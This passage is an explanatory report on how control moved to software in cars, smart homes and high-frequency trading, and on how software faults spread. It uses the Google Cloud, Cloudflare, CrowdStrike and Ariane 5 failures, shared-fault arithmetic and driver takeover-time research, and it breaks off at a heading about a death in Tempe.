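# Automated control in vehicles, smart homes and high-frequency trading, and how software errors spread

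## What has been handed to software in cars, homes and markets?

Automated control means that equipment measures and responds to conditions without a person directing each action. Governors kept steam engines at a steady speed in the eighteenth century, and thermostats have regulated heating since the 1880s. From the 1970s on, much of this work moved to software running on cheap microprocessors. Software now manages the engine and brakes of nearly every new car, drives several thousand taxis with nobody at the wheel, runs heating, lights and locks in millions of homes, and places most of the orders on some exchanges. In many of these uses, it acts before a person could intervene, so an error can take effect before anyone notices.

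### The control loop

Engineers describe an automated system as a control loop with four steps. The system measures something, decides what to do, acts, and measures again to check whether the action had the intended result. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature, compares it with the setting, starts the boiler and reads the temperature again a few minutes later.

The driver of an old car carries out all four steps, as did a trader on an exchange floor. People have since handed these steps to software gradually, usually leaving checking until last. Recovery from errors depends on checking, because whoever checks can still notice a wrong decision and undo it if there is time.

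| System | Sense | Decide | Act | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic throttle | Driver | Driver | Software | Driver |
| Stability control | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Driver assistance | Software and driver | Software | Software | Driver |
| Driverless taxi | Software | Software | Software | Software, with remote staff on request |
| Heating timer | Nobody | Household, in advance | Timer | Household |
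| Home automation rule | Software | Household, in advance | Software | Often nobody |
| Language-model assistant | Software | Software, from a spoken request | Software | Household, if at home |
| Order router | Software | Trader (what to buy), software (where) | Software | Trader |
| High-frequency trading | Software | Software | Software | Software limits, then staff |

### Faults, exceptions, silent errors and cascades

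Suppose a heating controller fetches a weather forecast from an internet service every night to work out when to start the boiler, and its programmer never considered that the temperature might be missing from the forecast. That omission is a fault, a defect that can make the system behave wrongly but may go unnoticed for years until certain conditions trigger it.

One January night the service sends an empty reply. The program cannot complete its calculation and raises an exception, a signal that an operation has failed. If the programmer wrote code to handle the exception, for instance by using the previous night's forecast, the house stays warm. Otherwise the program usually stops, and the boiler stays off.

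Now suppose the service sends the wrong temperature, 18 degrees above zero when it is actually 8 below. The calculation runs normally, and the boiler again stays off. This is a silent error, a wrong output that raises no signal. It is harder to catch than an exception because nothing prompts anyone to look. In both cases the family may wake up in a cold house. This is then an uncaught error, because neither a check in the program nor a person stopped it before it took effect.

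If the cold then freezes a pipe, and the pipe bursts and the water ruins the burglar alarm, this is a cascade, in which the failure of one system causes failures in others. If the same empty reply stops ten thousand controllers in ten thousand houses, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The controllers fail together because they share a program and a service, not because one damaged another.

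### Ordinary code and learned models

The controller above runs on ordinary code that a programmer wrote, so after a failure an engineer can usually find the line responsible and correct it. To build a learned model, developers train it on many examples, using a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples. No line in the model defines a traffic cone, so correcting an error usually means more training, which risks disturbing what already worked.

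Both kinds of software can fail silently, but learned models are especially prone to it. A model given input unlike its training examples will usually still produce an answer, which may look as confident as any other. Most of the products described below combine both kinds, so the question for each failure is which kind was at fault.

### Cars

In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Electronic throttle control, which carmakers began to introduce in the 1980s, replaced the cable with a sensor at the pedal, a motor at the valve and a computer that works out how far to open the valve. The driver still decides how fast to go and has given up only the physical action of opening the valve. Carmakers wanted the change partly to improve fuel economy and reduce emissions, and partly so that other functions could use the same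 motor.

Stability control, on the market since 1995, is one of those functions. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the car's actual rotation. When the two diverge, as in a skid, it brakes individual wheels and reduces engine power. No driver could do this, because a single pedal brakes all four wheels and a driver takes around a second to react. Safety was the reason for this change, and the United States has required the system on new passenger cars since the 2012 model year. Throttle and stability control both run on ordinary code. Neither is easy to take back from software, because a car with an electronic throttle has no cable to fall back on, and a carmaker could not lawfully sell a new car in the United States without stability control.

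Driver assistance went further, since the software steers and brakes for long stretches and not only in emergencies. To keep the stages apart, the industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body:

- Level 0: the person drives, though software may warn or briefly intervene.
- Level 1: software controls either steering or speed.
- Level 2: software controls both, and the driver must watch the road throughout.
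- Level 3: software does all the driving under set conditions, and the person must take over on request.
- Level 4: software does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped area, and needs nobody to take over.
- Level 5: software could drive wherever a person could.

The levels describe how driving duties are divided between the person and the software, not how well the software drives. A car that drives across a city for an hour without a mistake is still at Level 2 if its driver has to supervise. In this report, "driver assistance" means Levels 1 and 2, and a "driverless vehicle" is one that operates at Level 4.

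The higher levels also needed a different kind of software. Engineers can write a formula that holds a car at a steady speed, but nobody has written workable rules for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image in all weathers. Developers therefore train models to recognise objects, predict how they will move and, increasingly, choose the car's path. Ordinary code still turns that path into steering and braking commands and enforces fixed limits. Some of the training now happens in simulation. The Chinese technology company Baidu trains its robotaxis with a model called Apollo World, which Baidu says can generate up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day (ChinaTechNews.com, *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026).

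Most figures for driverless fleets come from the operators. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026). Eight months earlier, in *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported 3,000 vehicles driving more than four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per vehicle per day. Waymo served 13 US metropolitan areas at the start of September, but it does not disclose exact local fleet sizes, and the breakdown in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) is based on Bloomberg estimates.

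California's figures are firmer because operators there report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the commission's data to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, so nobody in the car could notice a mistake. About 70 remote staff at any one time handle queries from the whole fleet.

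Among Chinese companies, Pony.ai reported 2,768 robotaxis worldwide at the end of September 2026, and WeRide reported more than 2,300 a month later, according to *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现* (刘, 2026). *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长* (虎嗅网, 2026) put WeRide's fleet at just over 1,800 at the end of July. These totals do not separate driverless vehicles from those that still carry a safety driver. Together with Waymo's fleet, they come to roughly 9,000. That excludes Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese operator, which 虎嗅网 reports was in 30 cities as of October, without giving a fleet size. The number of robotaxis is tiny compared with the more than one billion cars in the world, but it is growing every month.

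Operators argue that software will crash less often than people do, and removing the driver also cuts costs. Pony.ai's finance chief said in November that its vehicles in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn more than they cost to run. 刘 lists seven costs in that calculation, including depreciation, insurance, charging and the pay of remote and ground staff, but no driver's wage. The company as a whole still loses money, and its research spending in the quarter exceeded its revenue, so it needs many more such vehicles to cover its overheads. Putting a supervisor back into every car would require several shifts of drivers per vehicle and remove the saving on which the business depends. Some newer designs also have no steering wheel for a supervisor to use.

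### Homes

The first automated devices in the home followed a fixed schedule. A mechanical timer switches the heating on at six whether or not anyone is in, and the household notices if it goes wrong. The connected devices that spread in the 2010s could use information from motion detectors, cameras and the location of the owner's phone. Many also relied on remote servers for part of their decision-making. When someone taps "unlock" in an app, the command may travel to the manufacturer's servers and back before the bolt moves, even if the phone is a metre from the door.

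This arrangement is cheap for manufacturers because a bulb or a lock needs little computing power of its own and the company can add functions after the sale. Households can control their devices from anywhere and set automation rules such as "if the hall sensor detects movement after sunset, turn on the light". Such a rule is code, even when a householder writes it on a phone. The owner decides once, in advance, and the rule then runs for years, often with nobody paying attention.

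Speech recognition brought learned models into the home, and since 2025 language models, which generate text and can interpret loosely worded requests, have been taking over the deciding step as well. Amazon opened Alexa+, its language-model assistant, to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, as TechRepublic reported in *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). Amazon describes Alexa+ as built on language models, with groups of systems, programming interfaces and instructions, which it calls "experts", carrying out particular kinds of task, such as home control. It is fairly clear from this description that a learned model works out what the speaker wants and largely conventional software operates the device. A reviewer for Consumer Reports found the assistant a big step forward for controlling a smart home, with an occasional "weird glitch"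 of the kind chatbots produce. Amazon says it reached tens of millions of Alexa+ customers and connected the assistant to tens of thousands of services and devices within nine months of launch.

It is harder to establish how many homes have handed over anything important. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 49% of US households with internet access owned at least one core smart home device, up 4 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Parks Associates' *Smart Home Growth Continues as Matter and AI Drive Ease of Use*. That count covers products as different as video doorbells and door locks. Parks, a market research firm, surveys 8,000 US households with internet access each quarter, according to its *19% of Smart Home Device Owners Pay for Subscription Service* (2026).

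A government survey gives more detailed and more modest estimates. CleanTechnica's *More U.S. Homes Used LEDs Over Other Bulb Types For Indoor Lighting* (2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveyed 16,676 respondents by web and post in late 2024 and early 2025, and estimated that 36% of homes had a smart speaker. According to EIA's *Electronics in U.S. homes, by number of household persons, 2024* (2026), 13.7 million of 132.5 million homes (about 10%) used a speaker to control lighting, about 12 million (about 9%) to control a security system, cameras or locks, and 8.2 million (about 6%) to control temperature. These three figures exclude homes that use only a phone app or an automatic rule, so the true extent of automation is larger.

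Parks, by contrast, reports that more than half of internet households own a smart speaker or display. Counting only internet households explains little of the gap, because the EIA found that about 127 million of the 132.5 million homes had internet access. Parks also collected its data later, included displays and surveyed different respondents, which may account for the rest. In the European Union, the level of use depends heavily on which devices are counted. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) reports that 70% of people aged 16 to 74 used some internet-connected device in 2024, but most of them used a connected television. Only 14% used connected energy management, 13% smart appliances and 12% connected home security.

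Households could in principle go back to switches, which many devices still have, but in practice they accumulate more equipment. Parks Associates' *The Intelligent Home* counts 26 million US households with six or more devices, and observes that people add control layers as they buy more, running some devices through a main platform and others through separate apps. A shared connection standard called Matter is meant to let people control everything through one interface, but Parks expects this to take years because so many older products do not support it. Owners also do not fully control the devices they have already installed. Parks notes that Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers, recently blocked other companies' smart home systems from working with its connected devices.

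### Markets

People on a trading floor used to see the price, decide whether to trade, shout or signal an order, and check the ticket afterwards. Computers took over the communication first. Instinet, founded in 1969, let institutions trade without an exchange floor, and Nasdaq began in 1971 by showing dealers' quotes on screens, though dealers still traded by telephone. Later the exchanges let computers match buyers with sellers, and most floors emptied.

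Order routers followed as the same share came to trade on many venues. A router compares prices across the venues, splits an order and sends each part where it will trade best. The investor still chooses what to buy. Market makers automated next. These firms continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. A program can keep quotes current in thousands of shares, compared with a handful for a human dealer.

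High-frequency trading applies the same speed to several strategies. Japan's Financial Services Agency defines the main ones in the Japanese edition of its market statistics, *高速取引行為の動向について* (2025). They are market making, arbitrage, which exploits price differences between related securities or between markets, and directional trading, which bets on short-term price movements. Much of this software is ordinary code, which its owners keep simple because every extra calculation takes time. Statistical and learned models help to forecast prices and set the parameters, although firms disclose little about how. Staff watch the totals and can halt a program, but they cannot review individual orders. In 2012 the US firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes before it stopped a faulty program.

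Japan has unusually good figures, because the law obliges high-speed traders to register and the regulator works from exchange data. The English edition, Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), covers the first half of 2025. It lists 55 registered firms, which accounted for:

- 32% to 37% of monthly trading value in shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, but about 75% of new orders and 85% of cancellations;
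- 35% to 50% of trading value in futures and options on the Osaka Exchange, and around 99% of new and cancelled orders.

The gap between orders and trades arises because these firms' programs post offers and withdraw them as prices change, so most offers never result in a trade. The value figures understate how often other investors trade with such a firm. The agency adds up purchases and sales, so a 35% share means that a high-speed trader was on at least one side of between 35% and 70% of the trading, depending on how much the firms traded with one another.

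Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. In *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, O'Connor (2025) attributes close to 45% of US share volume to non-bank market makers and high-frequency firms combined. O'Connor works for the broker Liquidnet and does not explain how the firms were identified. Global Trading's *Japanese buyside traders seek defence against HFT* compares Tokyo's 35% with 17% on Eurex, based on the outlet's own analysis, but Eurex is mainly a derivatives exchange, so the comparison mixes products.

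Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market can vary widely with the definition used, so a figure such as "about a third" or "nearly half" means little without its method. The European Securities and Markets Authority applied two methods to the same sample of 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013, as the law firm CMS sets out in *ESMA* (2014). Counting only firms that specialise in high-frequency trading gave 24% of value traded. Counting fast trading in each stock, whoever did it, included the investment banks and gave 43%, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*.

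Cost and speed drove the change in markets. The Financial Services Agency notes in its supervision guidelines the view that high-speed traders supply liquidity and that the resulting narrower spreads benefit ordinary investors. It also lists concerns about fairness, stability and the vulnerability of the systems. The agency's own statistics somewhat weaken the liquidity argument, since market making made up only about 15% of high-speed trading value in Tokyo shares, against 45% for directional strategies.

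A firm would find it difficult to slow down alone. Most exchanges rank orders by price and then by arrival time, so the fastest order at a given price trades first. A market maker that paused for a person's approval would also leave its old quotes in place while the price moved, and faster firms would trade against them at its expense. Slower investors in Japan complain about the advantage faster firms have, and new venues are beginning to offer alternatives. Junya Umeno, head of OneChronos's Japanese arm, told Global Trading that the venue would hold auctions at random moments about ten times a second, so that arriving first brings no advantage. Such auctions would reduce the reward for speed, but software would still match the orders faster than any person could follow.

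## How does one uncaught error reach thousands of machines?

The heating controller that stops when a weather service sends an empty reply is an invented example, but a very similar fault in ordinary code disrupted Google Cloud worldwide on 12 June 2025. Google Cloud rents computing power, storage and ready-made software to other companies. Blank fields in a database crashed a program that Google runs in all its regions, disrupting Spotify, Discord, Snapchat and many other services, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage took down swathes of the internet*.

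### From a blank field to a crash loop

Apps that use Google Cloud send it requests, for example to save a file. Before Google carries out a request, a program called Service Control checks whether the sender has permission and is within its quota, the amount of use its account allows. Each region has its own copies of Service Control and its own database of rules. The databases copy changes to one another within seconds so that a quota applies worldwide.

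Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of a Google customer whose online checkout was failing that day, reproduces Google's full incident report. The failure developed as follows:

1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Its programmers did not provide for a rule with missing values. Google released the code one region at a time, but no existing rule used the new check, so the faulty lines never ran and the cautious release revealed nothing.
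2. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an update added a rule that contained blank fields. Within seconds every region had a copy.
3. Service Control read the rule and tried to follow a pointer, a stored memory address that should lead to a piece of data. Because the field was blank, the pointer was null, which means that it led nowhere.
4. The program could not complete the operation and had no code for that situation, so it crashed.
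5. Service Control started again, read the same rule and crashed at the same point. It kept doing so, which engineers call a crash loop.

The program should have had an error handler at the fourth step. In many programming languages, an exception stops the running procedure and passes control to its caller, then to that procedure's caller, and so on until one has a handler for that kind of exception. If none does, the program ends. In other languages, following a null pointer ends the program at once, and the only protection is to check the pointer first. Google does not specify which applied here, but it attributes the crash to missing error handling.

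Large data centres restart crashed programs automatically, which works well when the cause is temporary, such as a brief network fault. On 12 June the cause was in the database, so every new copy of the program encountered it and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new check had an off switch, which they applied everywhere within 40 minutes, and the smaller regions began to recover. In some larger regions, such as us-central1 in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they relied on. Programmers usually prevent this with randomised exponential backoff. After each failed attempt, a program waits about twice as long as before, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, plus a random amount so that the copies don't all retry at once. Service Control had no such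 delay. The engineers had to hold back restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and Iowa took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover.

*Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) describes the overload as saturation, meaning that a system received more work than it could process. The overload was also a cascade from Service Control to the database. The crashes themselves were a common-cause failure, because Service Control in Iowa and in Europe read the same rule, and the crash in Iowa did not cause the one in Europe.

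Google (2025) reports that the main disruption lasted three hours, and lists 75 cloud products and 10 office products, such as Gmail, as affected. Rented computers that customers had already started kept running. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) shows that the last product to recover, a service that runs customers' learned models, did so at 18:18, about seven and a half hours after the start. GitLab, where programmers store and test their code, had an outage of 2 hours 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also disabled the system that publishes them. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost it at the same time as the services it monitored.

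### Handlers that make matters worse

An error handler can retry the operation, use the last good value, skip the step, refuse the request or shut the program down. The right choice depends on what the result is for. Google has promised that Service Control will in future "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks down. This is sensible for quotas because, at worst, some customers briefly use more than their share. Failing open would be dangerous for permissions, since strangers could reach customers' data. Software in a moving car has a harder choice, because stopping in a traffic lane is itself a hazard.

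The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 shows the damage a badly chosen response to an error can do. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the official inquiry. The rocket had two navigation units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the software tried to convert a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit one. The value exceeded 32,767, the largest a signed 16-bit number can hold, so the conversion raised an exception.

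The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception. The designers had assumed that exceptions would come from random hardware faults, so the other unit would still work. But the standby unit had failed on the same value and shut down one cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

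The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. The engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly and so never produced such a large value. They had identified seven variables that could cause this exception and protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values would stay within range, but did not check this against Ariane 5's trajectory. Lions and the board concluded that the unit should have continued to supply its best estimate. The corrections in the European Space Agency's response, *Ariane 501* (1996), include no longer letting a fault shut down the processor.

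Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 had a similar cause. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out unwanted visitors. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program (a "bot"). The model depends on a file that lists which traits of a request, called features, it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

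According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the bad file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.) The code checked the limit correctly and returned an error, but the next instruction was written to stop the program on any error. The failure was in the ordinary code around the learned model, and it happened before the model could score anything.

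Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped for about three hours. ThousandEyes' *The Internet Report* (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, so at first each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network recovered and failed again several times, and staff suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the bad files and installed an earlier one by hand. A handler that kept the previous file in use could have done this automatically.

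### How often error handling is to blame

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) tried to measure how common the problem is, which famous accidents cannot show. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010 in five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Two researchers separately read the discussion, logs, code and repair for each failure before agreeing on a cause. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures.

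They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of these, or 92%, the software had detected a survivable error and signalled it, and then handled it wrongly. Among the less severe failures the share was only 25%. The catastrophic failures break down as follows:

| Problem | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only recorded it | 25% |
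| The handler shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The handler was unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| Another mistake that simply running the handler in a test would have exposed | 23% |
| A more complex mistake in the handling | 34% |
| Error handling was not the cause | 8% |

One of the unfinished handlers brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user who reported it had to log in to each machine to clear the stuck programs. In another case, the programmers meant a handler to shut down only machines with an incompatible software version, but they wrote it so broadly that a temporary glitch in the central server shut down every storage machine in the cluster.

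The first four rows of the table add up to 58%, the share that Yuan and colleagues believe simple tests of handlers would have caught. They also wrote a program to search for the most obvious mistakes. In nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 instances of bad practice, and the developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. They also found that 98% of the failures could occur on three machines or fewer, even though most had come to light on large clusters. A company therefore rarely needs thousands of machines to find a fault, but any fault it misses will be present on all of them.

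The 92% is the share of catastrophic failures that involved bad error handling, not the chance that bad error handling leads to catastrophe. Errors that the software handled properly never became failures, so they are missing from the sample. The study is also more than a decade old and covers data systems, not cars or household devices. Cloudflare's outage and the Ariane 5 loss fit the study's main pattern. Google's outage does not, because Service Control never detected the blank field. Programmers made that kind of omission in only one case in the 2014 sample.

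### Errors that raise no signal

Exception handlers don't help if the software never raises an exception. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software in November 2025, and only the newer one crashed. The older version kept working with the faulty file and gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real people, while sites that did not use them saw no effect. During the outage, Cloudflare moved two of its own services back to the older version because the damage there was smaller. A silent error can therefore do less harm than a crash, but people outside the company would have found it harder to notice.

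Learned models tend to fail in this way because of how they produce an answer. A typical image classifier calculates a raw score for each category it knows and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the categories are open road, traffic cone and pedestrian, and an unfamiliar arrangement of barriers gives raw scores of 3.1, 0.4 and −0.2. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

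- open road: 22.2 ÷ 24.5 = 91%
- traffic cone: 1.5 ÷ 24.5 = 6%
- pedestrian: 0.8 ÷ 24.5 = 3%

Each step is valid arithmetic, so the program raises no exception. The 91% means only that "open road" scored far higher than the other two categories, not that the model's training data included anything like this scene. Developers can add checks, such as comparing the camera's result with another sensor's, but they have to decide in advance what counts as suspicious. Waymo's taxis made this type of error in 2025, when they drove past stopped school buses after a software update. The program kept running but made the wrong driving decision.

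Ordinary code can also fail silently. Early on 20 October 2026 a Google data centre in the United Kingdom lost its electricity supply. The site had two supply lines and a bank of generators, which a pair of controllers should have started automatically. As Google Cloud (2026) explains, staff had disconnected the second line for repairs a few days earlier. When a cable fault cut off the first line, both controllers still measured voltage on the second, because its sensors were on the supply side of the open switch. Their logic treated this as a healthy supply, so neither controller started the generators.

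The standby controller did not help because it ran the same logic as the active one and used the same sensors. Staff noticed the problem and tried to switch the building to a third power supply, but the control system blocked the command because of the same false reading. The batteries ran out before staff could complete the transfer another way. Google Cloud services in the region took about six hours to recover. The failure also spread to neighbouring data centres that still had power, because customers' programs moved there all at once and used up the spare capacity.

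The overall harm from silent errors is hard to estimate. Of the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, 44 were incorrect results, and only one of those was catastrophic, compared with 17 of the 74 unexpected shutdowns. However, the sample contains only failures that a user noticed and reported, so it probably leaves out many silent errors.

### What the machines have in common

CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 is probably the clearest example of a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike sells companies a security program, called the sensor, that runs on each computer and receives frequent small files describing new methods of attack. Microsoft estimated that one faulty file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

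CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released that February. One part of the software expected 21 input values, but another part supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because the files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never read it. The file of 19 July required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, accessed invalid memory and crashed Windows.

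Several checks should have caught this. CrowdStrike had tested with files that accepted any value in the 21st position, so the tests did not trigger the fault. The program that validated new files was built to expect 21 values from the sensor, the same mistake as in the software it was supposed to protect. An exception handler could not have helped, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an invalid memory access of this kind stops the whole computer. The sensor also loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again as soon as they restarted. About 99% of sensors were back online ten days later. CrowdStrike notes that the files are separate from the learned models in its sensor, so this was another failure of ordinary code.

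In this case the computers ran the same code, received the same update and were all programmed to respond to the error by halting. They also shared a common trigger. Each crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of message between programs, which is frequent on any Windows computer. If the trigger had been rare, such as a particular date format or an unusual printer, the crashes would have been spread over weeks and CrowdStrike could have withdrawn the file after the first few.

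A failure in a shared cloud service can disrupt many machines at once, even if they run quite different software. Google Cloud reported that on 27 February 2026, a change to the settings of a safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini language models raised their error rates on its cloud for almost two hours. Products that relied on those models, such as customer service assistants, were liable to fail too. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, household devices and other products stopped working.

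The immediate trigger of the Google, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages was a change to data, not to the program that crashed. All three companies had procedures for releasing programs carefully. Google had sent its new code out region by region, and CrowdStrike tested each sensor version extensively. But all three companies' rules and files went everywhere within seconds or minutes. CrowdStrike accurately describes its files as configuration data rather than code, but that did not make them safer.

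The companies had reasons for this speed. Attackers change their methods quickly, so a delayed filter update reduces protection, and a quota that differs between regions is hard to enforce. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its files in stages, and Google has promised to spread data changes gradually. Hochstein asks whether this could create a new kind of failure, in which regions conflict because only some have the new data. The alternating good and bad files at Cloudflare suggest the concern is reasonable, although in that case a gradual change mainly made the fault harder to diagnose.

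### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose a company operates 3,000 machines, and that each has a probability of 0.001 of failing in any given hour. The expected number of failures is 3,000 × 0.001 = 3 per hour. This holds whether the machines fail independently or all together because of one shared fault, but the hours look very different:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
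| Expected failures per hour | 3 | 3 |
| Expected failures per year | 26,280 | 26,280 |
| Standard deviation per hour | 1.7 | 95 |
| Chance of an hour with no failures | 5% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 100 or more failures in an hour | about 1 in 10¹¹² | 1 in 1,000 |

If the machines fail independently, ten or more will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 hours, and a hundred practically never will. When they share a fault, the company sees no failures for about six weeks at a time, and then all 3,000 machines stop. The difference matters because the staff and spare equipment available to handle failures are limited. Waymo has about 70 remote staff working at a time, who could easily attend to three stopped vehicles an hour, but if 3,000 stopped at once, each person would have 43 to deal with.

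Real systems have both kinds of fault. Reliability engineers often describe the mixture with a number called beta, the share of a machine's failures that come from a shared cause. If beta is 1% in the example above, each machine has a 0.00099 probability of failing alone in a given hour, and the whole fleet has a 0.00001 probability of failing together. The average is still three failures an hour, but the whole fleet now stops once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. With independent machines, this would practically never happen.

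The same calculation shows why a backup can add less protection than expected. If two units fail independently, each with probability 0.001, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If 10% of their failures have a shared cause, that probability rises about a hundredfold, to 0.0001, or one in 10,000. For a design error in identical software, such as the one in Ariane 5's navigation units, beta is close to 100% and the second unit adds almost no protection.

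Beta is also hard to measure. A fleet that stops completely once every 11 years on average has a 92% chance of getting through its first year without a total stop. During that year the operator would see only single failures, about three an hour, and could easily conclude that its machines fail independently.

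## Can a human driver catch the software's errors in time?

At Level 2 the software steers and brakes, and the driver is the last check on it. This check matters most when the software makes an error without sounding an alarm, such as when it mistakes a lorry across the road for open road. The driver then has to notice the mistake, decide what to do and act before the car reaches the lorry. Research going back decades suggests that people are poorly suited to this job and can get worse at it as the software improves.

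### The ironies of automation

The best-known statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks that designers know how to automate. Operators keep the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. These are the hardest parts of the job, and automation takes away the practice that prepared people for them.

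Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when they take over. They usually take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

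Operators also struggle to keep watching. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and better at them than a person, the operator cannot check them as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

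This argument relied on other people's studies, and cars differ from chemical plants. A driver can see the road directly, and a car heading for a wall is more obviously wrong than a drifting pressure reading. However, a plant operator may have several minutes to work out what is happening, while a driver usually has seconds. Bainbridge thought failures that fast required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

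### How long drivers take to resume control

Takeover time is the time from when a warning sounds or a hazard appears until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Many studies tested drivers in several conditions, such as with and without a phone in hand, so together they produced 520 average times. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

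At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres every second, which gives the following distances:

| Condition | Takeover time (seconds) | Distance travelled (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest average | 0.69 | 23 |
| Mean for urgent situations | 2.25 | 75 |
| Mean for all conditions | 2.72 | 91 |
| Mean with a handheld device | 3.61 | 120 |
| One standard deviation above the overall mean | 4.17 | 139 |
| Slowest average | 19.79 | 660 |

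The car covers these distances before the driver acts. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 69 metres, so a driver with the average takeover time would need about 160 metres in total to stop.

The slowest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people tend to use the time they have. The table compares group averages, but individuals also vary. In the countdown experiment, drivers' times had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, including any who have fallen asleep, so Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or to decide how much warning is safe.

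Comparisons within the same study give better evidence of causes. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 44 metres. Drivers responded a second faster to their second takeover than to their first, which supports Bainbridge's point about practice. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers on real roads might react faster or slower than those in the studies. Only five of the studies used a real car, and people may react less urgently when they know a crash cannot hurt them. But many participants repeated the test, which made them faster, and the averages left out those who never reacted. The studies also let drivers take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, which many Level 2 systems do not allow.

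A more serious limitation is that 486 of the 520 conditions included a request to take over. The experiments therefore mostly measure how quickly people respond to an alarm. When the software makes an error without raising an alarm, the driver may take far longer to notice.

### The death in Tempe

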